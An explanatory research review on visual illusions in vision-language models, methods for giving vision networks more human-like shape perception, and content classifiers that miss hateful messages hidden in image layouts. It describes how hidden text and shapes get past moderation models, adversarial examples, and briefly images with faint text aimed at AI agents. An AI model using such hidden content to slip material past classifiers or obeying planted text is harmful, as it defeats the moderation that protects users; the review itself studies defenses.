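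Only disclosing the correct answer brought the model's response close to the top dot. Naming the illusion made little difference, and neither did telling the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the geometry. But for the 25 classic illusions, asking for the fact was enough, perhaps because those have a well-known factual answer and this one does not.

### Percept or learned description?

Several results favour the view that VLMs have something like human percepts. Sonnet's answers followed the inducers in new drawings and changed when the inducers were moved. The answers stayed the same whether Sonnet was given a true statement or a false one, much as people still see an illusion when they know the truth. Simple CNNs reproduce some illusions without any language, so it would not be surprising if a VLM's encoder did too.

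The other reading is that the models have learned how people describe pictures. $D$ rules out a fixed preference for one side, but not a learned rule such as "the line with outward fins looks longer". A model using that rule only has to find the fins to score 1.00, however accurately it represents the lengths. Telling it the truth about the lengths wouldn't change its answer, because that doesn't change how people describe the lines. The effect of thinking also fits this reading better. People see illusions at a glance, but Haiku's answers hardly followed the inducers until it could reason first. This evidence is suggestive at best, since more reasoning could also mean a more careful comparison.

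The correct answers about physical facts are ambiguous too. To check that the models could see small differences, Watanabe made one side 10% larger in some drawings, and every model except Haiku with thinking off noticed this at least 99% of the time. But those drawings had no inducers, and in every drawing with inducers the textbook answer was true. So Sonnet may have compared the lines accurately or recalled that the lines in such figures are equal, as GPT-5 seems to have done in VI-Probe. Drawings that combined inducers with a real difference would distinguish these explanations.

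Watanabe concludes that the data are consistent with either a percept or a learned description. The study tested two models from one company and no people. A better test would measure the strength of the effect as well as its direction. The Müller-Lyer illusion grows as the fins get sharper, and a rule about which line looks longer doesn't specify how much longer it looks. If a model's errors varied with the angle as people's do, a verbal rule would be a much less plausible explanation.

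### When sharing an illusion helps

Susceptibility to illusions is a defect in a model used for measurement. A model that reads technical drawings or medical scans should report the actual length, and Watanabe and colleagues warn that a model can give a biased answer even when its encoder represents the length correctly. Ullman notes that we might not want a self-driving car to make the same perceptual mistakes as people.

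One remedy is to remove the parts of the picture that cause the illusion before the model receives it. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a competition whose pictures included original and altered illusions. To compare two circles, for example, the program cut away the surroundings and laid a mirror image of one circle over the other, so any difference in size appeared as a ring. With special prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.5% right on 630 images. The method used a separate procedure for each of seven known types of illusion, so it would not help with an unfamiliar type.

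A model can better interpret what people mean if it accounts for how things look to them. If someone refers to "the larger red circle" in a picture where both circles are the same size, a model that uses only the measurements can't identify which one they mean. Shinozaki and colleagues add that the model doesn't have to be susceptible to the illusion itself, as long as it can predict what people see.

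An illusion can improve people's performance. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, describe Mach bands, an effect that exaggerates contrast where light and dark areas meet and helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. They suggest that AI might benefit from similar mechanisms, but it may not need them, because a program can read faint differences directly from the pixel values. Road designers also use illusions, such as markings that slow drivers down by making them feel they are going faster than they are. A model has to predict this illusion to assess the markings, but it needs the true speed to drive the car.

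Content classifiers and overseers may need to know both how a picture looks to people and what is physically in it. If people will see a message hidden in a picture, its effect on them doesn't depend on whether anyone drew the letters outright. But an overseer checking a measurement in a chart needs to know the actual measurement. Watanabe's results suggest that the wording of the question can determine which kind of answer a model gives, so the instructions should specify which is needed. Answers about appearance are useful only if they depend on the picture. A classifier that reported a shape whether or not people could see one would flag harmless images along with harmful ones.

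## Training methods that make perception more human-like

Making a content classifier see as people do requires changing which information it relies on. Blurring the input brings a model's shape bias and errors closer to people's without retraining. Other methods change the model's training images, training objective or architecture. Several of these raise shape bias, but a network can do that just by learning to ignore texture, so their results on other measures matter more.

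### Repainted photographs

Networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture partly because texture predicts the label so well. Geirhos and colleagues removed this cue by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps roughly its outline, but unrelated brushstrokes replace its fur. They used a different style-transfer technique from the one used to make the cue-conflict test, so a network couldn't do well on the test merely by learning one technique's quirks.

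Training on these pictures alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but lowered its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of pictures avoided most of this drop in accuracy. The table also shows how well each network located objects in Pascal VOC, another photo collection (higher scores are better).

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
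|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The 81% shape bias and the good accuracy belong to different networks, so these results don't show that one network can have both.

The network trained only on repainted pictures handled noise, low contrast and most other distortions better than the ordinary one, but not blur. None of these distortions were in its training images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it did worse on blur because the paintings contained a lot of fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges. People can still make out the overall shape of a blurred object, so this weakness may mean that the network was using local contours.

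Doshi and colleagues found that stylized training raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the Configural Shape Score (CSS), which measures whether a model can recognize two animals made from the same patches. Removing the background texture from cue-conflict pictures raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as stylized training did on the standard pictures. Maps of which parts of a picture most affected the stylized ResNet-50's answer often highlighted small, textured fragments instead of the whole object.

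BagNets' poor results on repainted pictures are consistent with this, because a contour can be too long for a BagNet's window yet span only part of the animal.

### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their sight takes years to mature. This may help them learn to use overall shape, because coarse structure is nearly all they can see at first. Some evidence comes from children born with cataracts, whose vision is already sharper than a newborn's when surgery first lets them see. They can later tell faces apart by local features but miss changes in how the features are arranged.

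Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned this idea into a training schedule. They combined decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and fitted curves to them. As training proceeds, the simulated viewer gets older, by one to four months with each pass through the training pictures. A program alters every picture to suit the viewer's current age in three ways:

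- Acuity: it blurs the picture, less and less with age. For a picture 100 pixels wide, a blur of 4 pixels imitates 20/600 vision, in which a viewer has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600.
- Colour: it blends the picture with a grey copy, and the share of colour grows with age.
- Contrast: it breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes the ones that are too faint for a viewer of that age.

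The threshold for deleting a wave at age $t$, in months, is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strict the threshold is at birth and how fast it falls. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and nothing is deleted. All the tests use unaltered, sharp pictures.

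In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the schedule tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 90%, compared with about 96% for adults. Lu and colleagues had chosen the three versions using a smaller collection, partly for their scores on the cue-conflict test. When they applied the same settings to ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, the gains persisted. The balanced version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including ViTs.

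Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on. Training with the contrast change alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone, 44% for blur with colour, and 85% for all three together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's large-scale structure, while weak waves carry texture. By that account, the schedule resembles stylized training in that it hides texture for much of the training, so its high shape bias is open to the same doubt.

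Results from IllusionBench partly address that doubt. Each of its 6,874 pictures arranges the parts of a scene to form one of 16 hidden shapes. The shape-tuned version, trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 14.3% for one trained on stylized pictures, and 17.1% for the best ViT. VLMs from 2024 and early 2025 reached at most about 21%, even when prompted to look for a shape.

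The developmental network therefore learned something that stylized training did not teach. It may have become better at relating distant parts. But the hidden shapes are also large, coarse patterns, so a network that ignores faint detail might find them without getting better at relating distant parts. A CSS test could help decide between these explanations, but Lu and colleagues didn't run one. The network also missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, and the version tuned for accuracy named only 16.4% of them.

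The balanced version was also better at recognizing distorted pictures. When the distortion was severe, its accuracy was about twice that of an ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as high under faults such as heavy compression. The gain on blur is to be expected because the training schedule includes blur, but the schedule includes no noise or snow. Accuracy under one standard type of deliberate attack rose from 11% to 39%.

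Other groups have tried similar schedules, with smaller effects on shape. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ResNets and ViTs, without labels, on video from a camera worn by a young child. The networks learned to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames, which went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour over the first 30% of training. In three of the four set-ups, these networks made fewer errors on distorted ImageNet photographs than networks with standard training, and in the fourth they did equally well.

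Shape bias rose from 19.8% to 29.1% in the most successful set-up and stayed at 19% in another. Results on silhouettes were inconsistent, with one ViT improving from 51.1% to 62.2% and one ResNet falling from 54.4% to 41.1%. Cai and colleagues describe the shape bias as even more pronounced on silhouettes, but their figures don't support this. The scores are imprecise because both tests covered only three categories.

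The effect was likely weaker in part because this schedule did not vary contrast, the component that mattered most in Lu and colleagues' results. The networks also learned from far fewer images, about 35,000 video frames. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports a similar gain in robustness for CNNs trained on gradually sharper images, and leaves ViTs to future work.

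The order of the training stages matters. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, the network had a lower shape bias. In a related experiment with object videos, Cai and colleagues found that the error score on distorted pictures was 84.8 when training went from grey to colour, 87.3 in random order, 90.8 with full colour throughout and 94.1 in reverse order. Starting with poor sight therefore adds to the benefit of seeing varied pictures.

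### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is a picture with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training looks for such a change to each training picture and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. In symbols, it chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

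Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the change to the picture and $L$ the size of the network's error. The inner part finds the most harmful change, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. The limit $\epsilon$ is often 4/255, so no colour value in the picture may change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training does not target shape, yet it produces some of the highest shape-bias scores of any CNN. Other measures don't show that these networks see shape better. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training raised shape bias but left CSS unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. On the original cue-conflict pictures, the twelve shifted strongly towards shape. On REFINED-BIAS, which tests each cue alone, they showed no significant shift and were no more sensitive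 to shape or texture.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially for comparison. These networks resisted attacks like the ones they had trained on, but the balanced developmental network was about twice as accurate under random noise that turns scattered pixels black or white. Adversarial training also took 4.6 times as much computation.

Earlier studies nonetheless give some reason to think that adversarial training makes networks more like people. They found that pictures designed to change an adversarially trained network's response often changed people's responses too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these networks also draw category boundaries where people do.

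They used four classifiers with high robustness scores: two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each test image, they picked two of the classifiers and gave each a different target category, such as lion for one and race car for the other. They then searched for an image $x$ that would make both classifiers confident in their own targets, by minimizing

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

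where $f(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to its target $A$, and $g(B \mid x)$ is the same for the second classifier and target $B$. The images came from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so they contained object-like forms and not just noise. The search repeatedly tried a batch of inputs to the generator and moved towards the ones that worked best.

Eight categories allow 56 ways to assign two different targets to a pair of classifiers. The study used three images for each assignment with each of six classifier pairs, for a total of 1,008 images. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image by choosing between its two target categories, with no time limit.

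Each classifier predicted people's choices on images built against it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The majority choice of the other participants predicted each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

The design forced the average over the four classifiers to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed and every human choice matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged as a given classifier did, that classifier scored 86% to 88%. With real people, none of the four was clearly closer to human judgments than the others.

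Testing classifiers on images they played no part in making gives a fairer comparison. The four original classifiers agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on images built against other models. Seventeen other robust classifiers averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. The more robust of those seventeen did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to natural photographs. It doesn't directly affect the boundaries the network draws further away, where the study's odd images lie. All the classifiers in the study were adversarially trained, so it doesn't show whether the training made them more or less like people. It does show that a network can be robust to small changes without having human-like categories.

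### AligNet: teaching which things belong together

Another approach is to train directly on people's judgments. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) does this with AligNet, a method that uses people's odd-one-out choices among three pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

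An existing collection, THINGS, contains millions of such human judgments, but they cover only a few thousand images. A large model trained on so few would fit those images closely and lose much of what it already knew. The researchers therefore took three steps:

1. They built a teacher. They kept the weights of a SigLIP encoder fixed and trained only a small added layer, which turns each picture's vector $x$ into $Wx + b$, until similarities between the new vectors predicted people's choices. The teacher also learned how divided people were over each choice.
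2. They had the teacher judge new pictures. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's vectors, and repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's judgments of these triplets formed a collection of millions of simulated human choices.
3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce these judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

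For three pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two vectors and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model commits to one answer. Training brings the student's three probabilities close to the teacher's. The student thus learns the relative similarity of all three pairs, which is more informative than the winning choice alone.

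The researchers tested the student models against new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, retraining raised the models' agreement with the majority choice from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, which a model can exceed by learning the typical answer. The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where the retrained models reached 59–63% and people 66%. The improvement of up to 93.5% mentioned in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) is a relative gain, meaning that one model's agreement on broad categories nearly doubled.

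After the training, the student models also tended to be more uncertain when people took longer to respond. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The training also improved ordinary recognition. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The models were also better at recognizing categories when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

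AligNet aligns models with people on how similar concepts are, which is different from how they perceive shape. Before the training, one ViT represented lizards much like plants and fruit that shared their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it represented them more like other animals. But a model can represent a lizard as similar to a fox and still recognize the lizard by its scales. The training pictures are ordinary photographs in which shape and texture agree, so a model can do the task without using the arrangement of parts. The method may help a classifier judge what a detected object has in common with forbidden ones, but the classifier can't make that comparison for a figure hidden in foliage that it hasn't detected.

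### Wider windows and distant connections

Changes to the architecture can make it easier for a model to combine distant parts of a picture. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) tests a small change that needs almost no training. Many CNNs contain a max-pooling layer, which slides a small window over a map of responses and keeps the largest value at each position. Dilation spreads out the values that the window samples, so a three-by-three window covers a five-by-five area. Sawada and colleagues dilated this layer in ResNeXt-50, a CNN from 2017, kept all its filters fixed and retrained only the last layer on six small image datasets.

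| Pictures | Normal pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape, but they didn't use a cue-conflict test. The gains are small, and accuracy fell on sketches, which have almost no texture. The large loss on dog breeds could mean that the network relied less on fur, or that the fixed filters worked worse on input they hadn't been trained on.

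The paper also proposes a rule for when to use wider pooling. A program smooths away an image's fine texture and measures how similar the result is to the original, where 1 means identical. Wider pooling is meant for image collections that score above 0.8. The rule was right for only two of the four collections it selected. Wider pooling worsened results on the other two, sketches (0.999) and anime faces (0.821).

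Even in its first layer, a ViT can connect distant patches, but the low CSS of the label-trained ViT-B/16 shows that this ability isn't enough by itself. A model apparently has to learn to use these connections during training, as DINOv2 did.

Attention may work better when combined with local processing. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, two designs that build up from local detail to wider context, recognized contour drawings better than plain ViTs did. Their cue-conflict scores didn't reflect this advantage, and Swin scored lower than the ViTs.

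Doshi and colleagues tested networks in which only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. Silencing more units raised shape bias but did not improve the configural shape score (CSS).

The table compares the main methods on several measures. A dash means that none of these studies tested that method on that measure. Max-pool dilation has dashes throughout because its experiments measured only accuracy.

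| Method | Shape bias | CSS | Shapes hidden in scenes | Distorted or difficult images | Agreement with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images | 22% to 81% | Little or no gain | 8.7% to 14.3% | Better, except for blur | – |
| Developmental visual diet | 34% to 70–90% | – | 8.7% to 16.4–36.2% | Better | – |
| Adversarial training | Higher | Little or no gain | Lower than with the developmental diet | Worse under some large distortions | 67%, against 81% between people |
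| AligNet | – | – | – | Better on difficult photographs | Higher for similarity of concepts |
| Max-pool dilation | – | – | – | – | – |

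## Content classifiers: when people see what the model misses

The case for training content classifiers to see as people do rests on four premises:

1. An image made for people does harm through what people see in it.
2. Classifiers sometimes miss what people see.
3. They miss it because they are poor at perceiving global shape.
4. Training them to see as people do is the best remedy.

### Harm and what people see

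A threat, an insult or a hateful symbol does most of its harm when someone recognizes it. But a private photograph published without consent harms the person in it even if no viewer recognizes them. Other images target AI agents, which may be able to read text too faint for people. A classifier that detected only what people can see would miss this text.

People also differ in what they see. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) made pictures of fogged mirrors in which an unrelated scene shows through a clearer patch shaped like an object, such as a guitar. Three to eleven people judged each of 500 pictures, choosing from ten possible objects. All of a picture's viewers chose correctly for 188 pictures, and none did for 31. A platform that wants its classifier to match human perception therefore has to decide how many viewers must notice something before it counts.

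### Hidden words and objects that models miss

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) reports that moderation models in earlier tests missed most hateful messages hidden in the layout of a scene. Tests with harmless content show the same weakness in general-purpose VLMs.

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures of ordinary scenes. Half contain a hidden word and half a hidden object, such as a cat or a face. Eleven VLMs, the newest from 2025, had to say whether anything was hidden. None found more than 1.8% of the words or 5.4% of the objects. Most still failed when the question named the hidden thing, and advice to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help.

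The Turing Eye Test in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 150 pictures with hidden text. Fifteen models, also from 2025 or earlier, had up to 32 attempts at each picture. Only one model read any of the text, and it did so in just one picture.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested people, using letters, digits and Chinese characters. The table compares the tests by their scores on unaltered pictures. A dash means the table has no human score for that test.

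| Test | What is hidden | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC-Bench | Words | – | 1.8% (two Qwen2-VL models) |
| HC-Bench | Objects | – | 5.4% (Grok 3) |
| Turing Eye Test | Text | – | 0% on the first attempt |
| Tu and colleagues | Characters in scenes | 99.0% | 5.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GestaltBench | English phrases | 88.6% | 17.5% (Llama 4 Maverick and LLaVA-NeXT-110B) |
| Semantic Apertures | Objects in fogged mirrors | 69.9% | 79.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

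Pu and colleagues report that models in GestaltBench did poorly on the phrases even though they were told in the prompt that the scene formed letters and advised to look as if from a distance. Reading itself isn't the problem for the strongest models. On ordinary text in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98.1% and Anthropic's Fable 5 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for people.

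The mirror pictures are the only test in the table that included models from late 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than the average person, and GPT-6 Luna scored 51.6%. These results are encouraging, but the test is much easier than the others because the models chose from ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. It also uses outlines of objects instead of words. The scores therefore don't show whether the newest models would find hidden text when nobody tells them what to look for.

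In these tests, models missed things that most people see. How much this matters to a platform also depends on how often its users upload such pictures, which the tests don't measure.

### Why shrinking a picture can help

If a model is distracted by fine detail, removing the detail should help it find the larger shape. Li and colleagues shrank the HC-Bench pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels and retested the same models. Accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini going from 0% on the full-size pictures to 100%.

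Tu and colleagues gave models each picture along with several copies, filtered and shrunk to different degrees. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on characters hidden in scenes from 3.8% to 77.2%. To find out why, they measured how much of a CLIP encoder's strongest attention fell on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for characters on a plain background but below 60% for hidden ones. Filtering out fine detail raised the share for hidden characters to 74%, and filtering and shrinking together raised it to 88%. They conclude that background detail draws attention away from the hidden shape.

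Fine detail may be only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on hidden text rose when they shrank the pictures but fell when they shrank them and then enlarged them again. Both procedures remove detail, but only the first leaves the letters small. Small letters span fewer of the encoder's patches, so the encoder has less information to combine across long distances. This fits the claim that models are poor at perceiving global shape, though Gao and colleagues attribute the result to reliance on coarse meaning and surface texture.

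The benefit of shrinking is also less reliable than the original results suggest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it in *ControlTrace* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 84 of the 112 HC-Bench pictures, leaving out those with non-Latin text. Without shrinking, the model found 3.6% of the objects and 3.6% of the words. The best sizes raised this to 30.4% for objects and 57.1% for words, far below the published 91% to 100%. An older Qwen model of the same size had scored 96% and 100% in the original study.

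Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues had people check the answers and accepted a general category, such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used an automatic rule that sometimes required a more specific name. The models and some of the questions also differed. Chen and Soydaner found that shrinking the images lowered the accuracy of a still smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, from 17.0% to 2.7%, perhaps because too little of the picture remained for its encoder.

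### Seven views of the same picture

Chen and Soydaner's defence, Adaptive View Retrieval, changes what the encoder receives without retraining it. It works in six steps:

1. A platform keeps a library of templates, which are plain drawings of the messages it wants to recognize. The experiment's library also included harmless digits.
2. A program makes seven views of the picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, an edge drawing with small gaps closed, a blurred copy, and three views that try to separate figure from ground. It makes the same seven views of every template.
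3. A CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns each view into a vector. A small trained network then adjusts the vector for comparison.
4. Another small network, called a gate, decides how much weight each view should have for this particular picture.
5. The system compares each view of the picture with the same view of each template and selects the template with the highest total score.
6. A separate network uses the weighted combination of the picture's vectors to decide whether the hidden content is harmful.

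For template $j$ and picture $x$, the score in the fifth step is

$$S_j(x) = \tau \sum_{k=1}^{7} \alpha_k(x)\,\langle z_x^{(k)}, z_j^{(k)} \rangle$$

Here $z_x^{(k)}$ and $z_j^{(k)}$ are the vectors for view $k$ of the picture and the template, and the angle brackets denote their similarity. The gate's weights $\alpha_k(x)$ add up to one, and $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. If only the blurred copy makes a hidden shape visible, the gate can give that view most of the weight.

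Every test picture contained either a hateful message or a harmless digit. The system caught 95.9% of the hateful messages and accepted 90.6% of the digits, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 93.2%. A version trained only on the original view reached 79.5%.

Most of the gain came from having the seven views, although Chen and Soydaner stress the importance of choosing among them for each picture. Giving all seven equal weight raised balanced accuracy to 89.1%, and using the gate to choose among them added another 4.1 points.

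### Is weak shape perception the cause?

CLIP's weights never changed, so the encoder could already represent many of the hidden shapes when given suitable views. Even the 79.5% result on the original views suggests that its output contained useful information that moderation models did not use. Much of the failure may therefore come from the views the encoder receives and how later parts of the system use its output.

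The experiment was easier than moderation, though, because the small networks had trained on the same kind of picture and the system only had to recognize messages in its library. Performance dropped on unfamiliar families of symbols.

Results from the Turing Eye Test point more directly to the encoder. Gao and colleagues retrained parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hidden text. Accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7% when they retrained only the encoder, and stayed at 0% when they retrained only the language model. Both results would make sense if the encoder preserves enough of a shape to match it with a known drawing, but too little for a language model to read any word that might appear.

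Low visibility is another cause. Vadaei and colleagues added the parts of their mirror pictures one at a time and tested DINOv2 at each stage. It correctly named 54.2% of the plain outlines placed in a mirror, 15.0% when grey fog covered the glass, and 6.5% when a scene showed through the outline. Most of the loss occurred before there was any competing scene, although the fog also changed the outline's contrast and appearance. They also trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's responses to the finished pictures. It chose the right one of 100 categories 36.4% of the time, compared with 15.0% for DINOv2's own classifier limited to the same categories. DINOv2's responses therefore contained some information that its own classifier did not use, though that information may not have been purely about shape.

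Weak perception of global shape is plausibly part of why classifiers miss content that people see, but distracting detail, low contrast and unused information also contribute. Some of these problems have simpler remedies than giving models human-like perception.

### Retraining, extra views or human review

The training methods that raise shape bias do not reliably help with hidden shapes. Vadaei and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s on plain black outlines. The ordinary network recognized 32.2% of them, one trained on stylized pictures 21.3%, and one with adversarial training 12.4%. On the finished mirror pictures, the networks scored 1.6%, 0.7% and 0.2%, in the same order. Lu and colleagues' developmental training worked better on scenes arranged into shapes, but still left nearly two thirds of them unrecognized.

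Training directly on hidden pictures works better. Chen and Soydaner cite results for a CLIP model that other researchers had trained to recognize hidden digits, clothes and animals. The table also shows Chen and Soydaner's own system, which used a retrained CLIP and the extra views for this test.

| Observer | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Retrained CLIP | 91.8% | 83.9% | 94.4% |
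| Retrained CLIP with seven views | 96.0% | 85.5% | 97.6% |

Retraining alone brought CLIP close to human performance or above it, and the extra views added another 1.6 to 4.2 points. But the retraining covered only one kind of picture, with ten possible answers each time. Gao and colleagues found that the gains from retraining an encoder did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. People don't need to practice each style separately, so these models have not learned to see as people do in general.

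A platform can give an existing model extra views of a picture without retraining it, but it still has to choose among the resulting answers. Chen and Soydaner report that seven views raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on HC-Bench from 17.0% to 98.2%. They counted a picture as correct if any view led to the right answer, but a platform would not know which answer was right. When Liu and colleagues took the most common of the seven answers instead, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got at most 8.9% of objects and 21.4% of words right. Liu and colleagues had to choose the image settings themselves because the original paper didn't specify them, so a better-tuned version might do better.

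Liu and colleagues' own method, ControlTrace, trains a small network to reconstruct the hidden pattern as a separate grey picture. A VLM then names what that picture shows. On 3,000 pictures with hidden objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 6.3% of the objects without help, 33.3% with Tu and colleagues' filtered copies and 60.2% with ControlTrace. For hidden words, ControlTrace (61.6%) and the filtered copies (63.4%) did about equally well. ControlTrace added only 7 milliseconds to the 139 the VLM needed alone, whereas asking it about seven views took more than a second. ControlTrace's success varied widely on pictures from other image generators.

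Human reviewers can recognize a message that isn't in any library and judge whether its context makes it harmful. Chen and Soydaner recommend their system as an aid to reviewers, who could check which view and template led to its decision. But reviewers normally see only the images that a classifier or a user has flagged, so they can correct false alarms but not misses that never reach them.

Reviewers can also miss the characters if they only glance at an image. People in Tu and colleagues' experiment were drawn to the background at first, then found the characters by squinting or moving back. Placing a small copy next to the original might therefore help reviewers as well as models.

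For hidden messages that a platform already knows about, there is better evidence for combining extra views with human review than for human-like training. Such training might work better for kinds of hidden content that nobody has anticipated, but retraining has so far produced only narrow gains, which are little evidence that it would.

### Symbols in innocent patterns

A classifier made more sensitive to hidden shapes may also detect shapes that nobody put there. People do this too, through pareidolia, which *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a paper about animal shapes in clouds, describes as the tendency to find faces, animals and other meaningful patterns in ambiguous images. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) found that vision models also respond to face-like objects, but that several label the faces "human" where people see an animal or a cartoon.

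Liu and colleagues measured false alarms by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name a hidden animal or object, or to answer "none". They also told the model that the image contained a hidden pattern, which may have encouraged false reports. The table's first row shows correct answers for faint hidden objects, and the other rows show false alarms.

| Pictures | Shrinking | Filtered copies | Seven views | ControlTrace |
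|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint hidden objects | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 10.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Scenes with dense texture | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Scenes containing stripes, checks and similar patterns | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Using seven views produced the fewest false alarms, but only because the model almost always answered "none" or views without the object outvoted the others. With shrinking and filtered copies, the model reported something hidden in ordinary photographs more often than it found the faint objects. Some of those reports may have named objects that were visible in the photographs.

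Even a low rate of false alarms matters when hidden content is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploads contain a faint hidden object. At these rates, ControlTrace would correctly name the object in 363 of them and falsely report hidden content in about 53,000 of the others, or about 145 false alarms for every correct answer. Most false alarms would have no effect, because a platform would act only on reports of forbidden content. But the figures show why Liu and colleagues say that recovered content needs independent verification.

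The language model can contribute to these errors by filling in likely words. When Liu and colleagues replaced hidden words with anagrams, accuracy with ControlTrace fell by 32 points. The drop suggests that familiar words are easier to report, although rearranging the letters also changed the overall shape. A bias toward familiar words could also lead the model to misread a few accidental strokes as a common insult.

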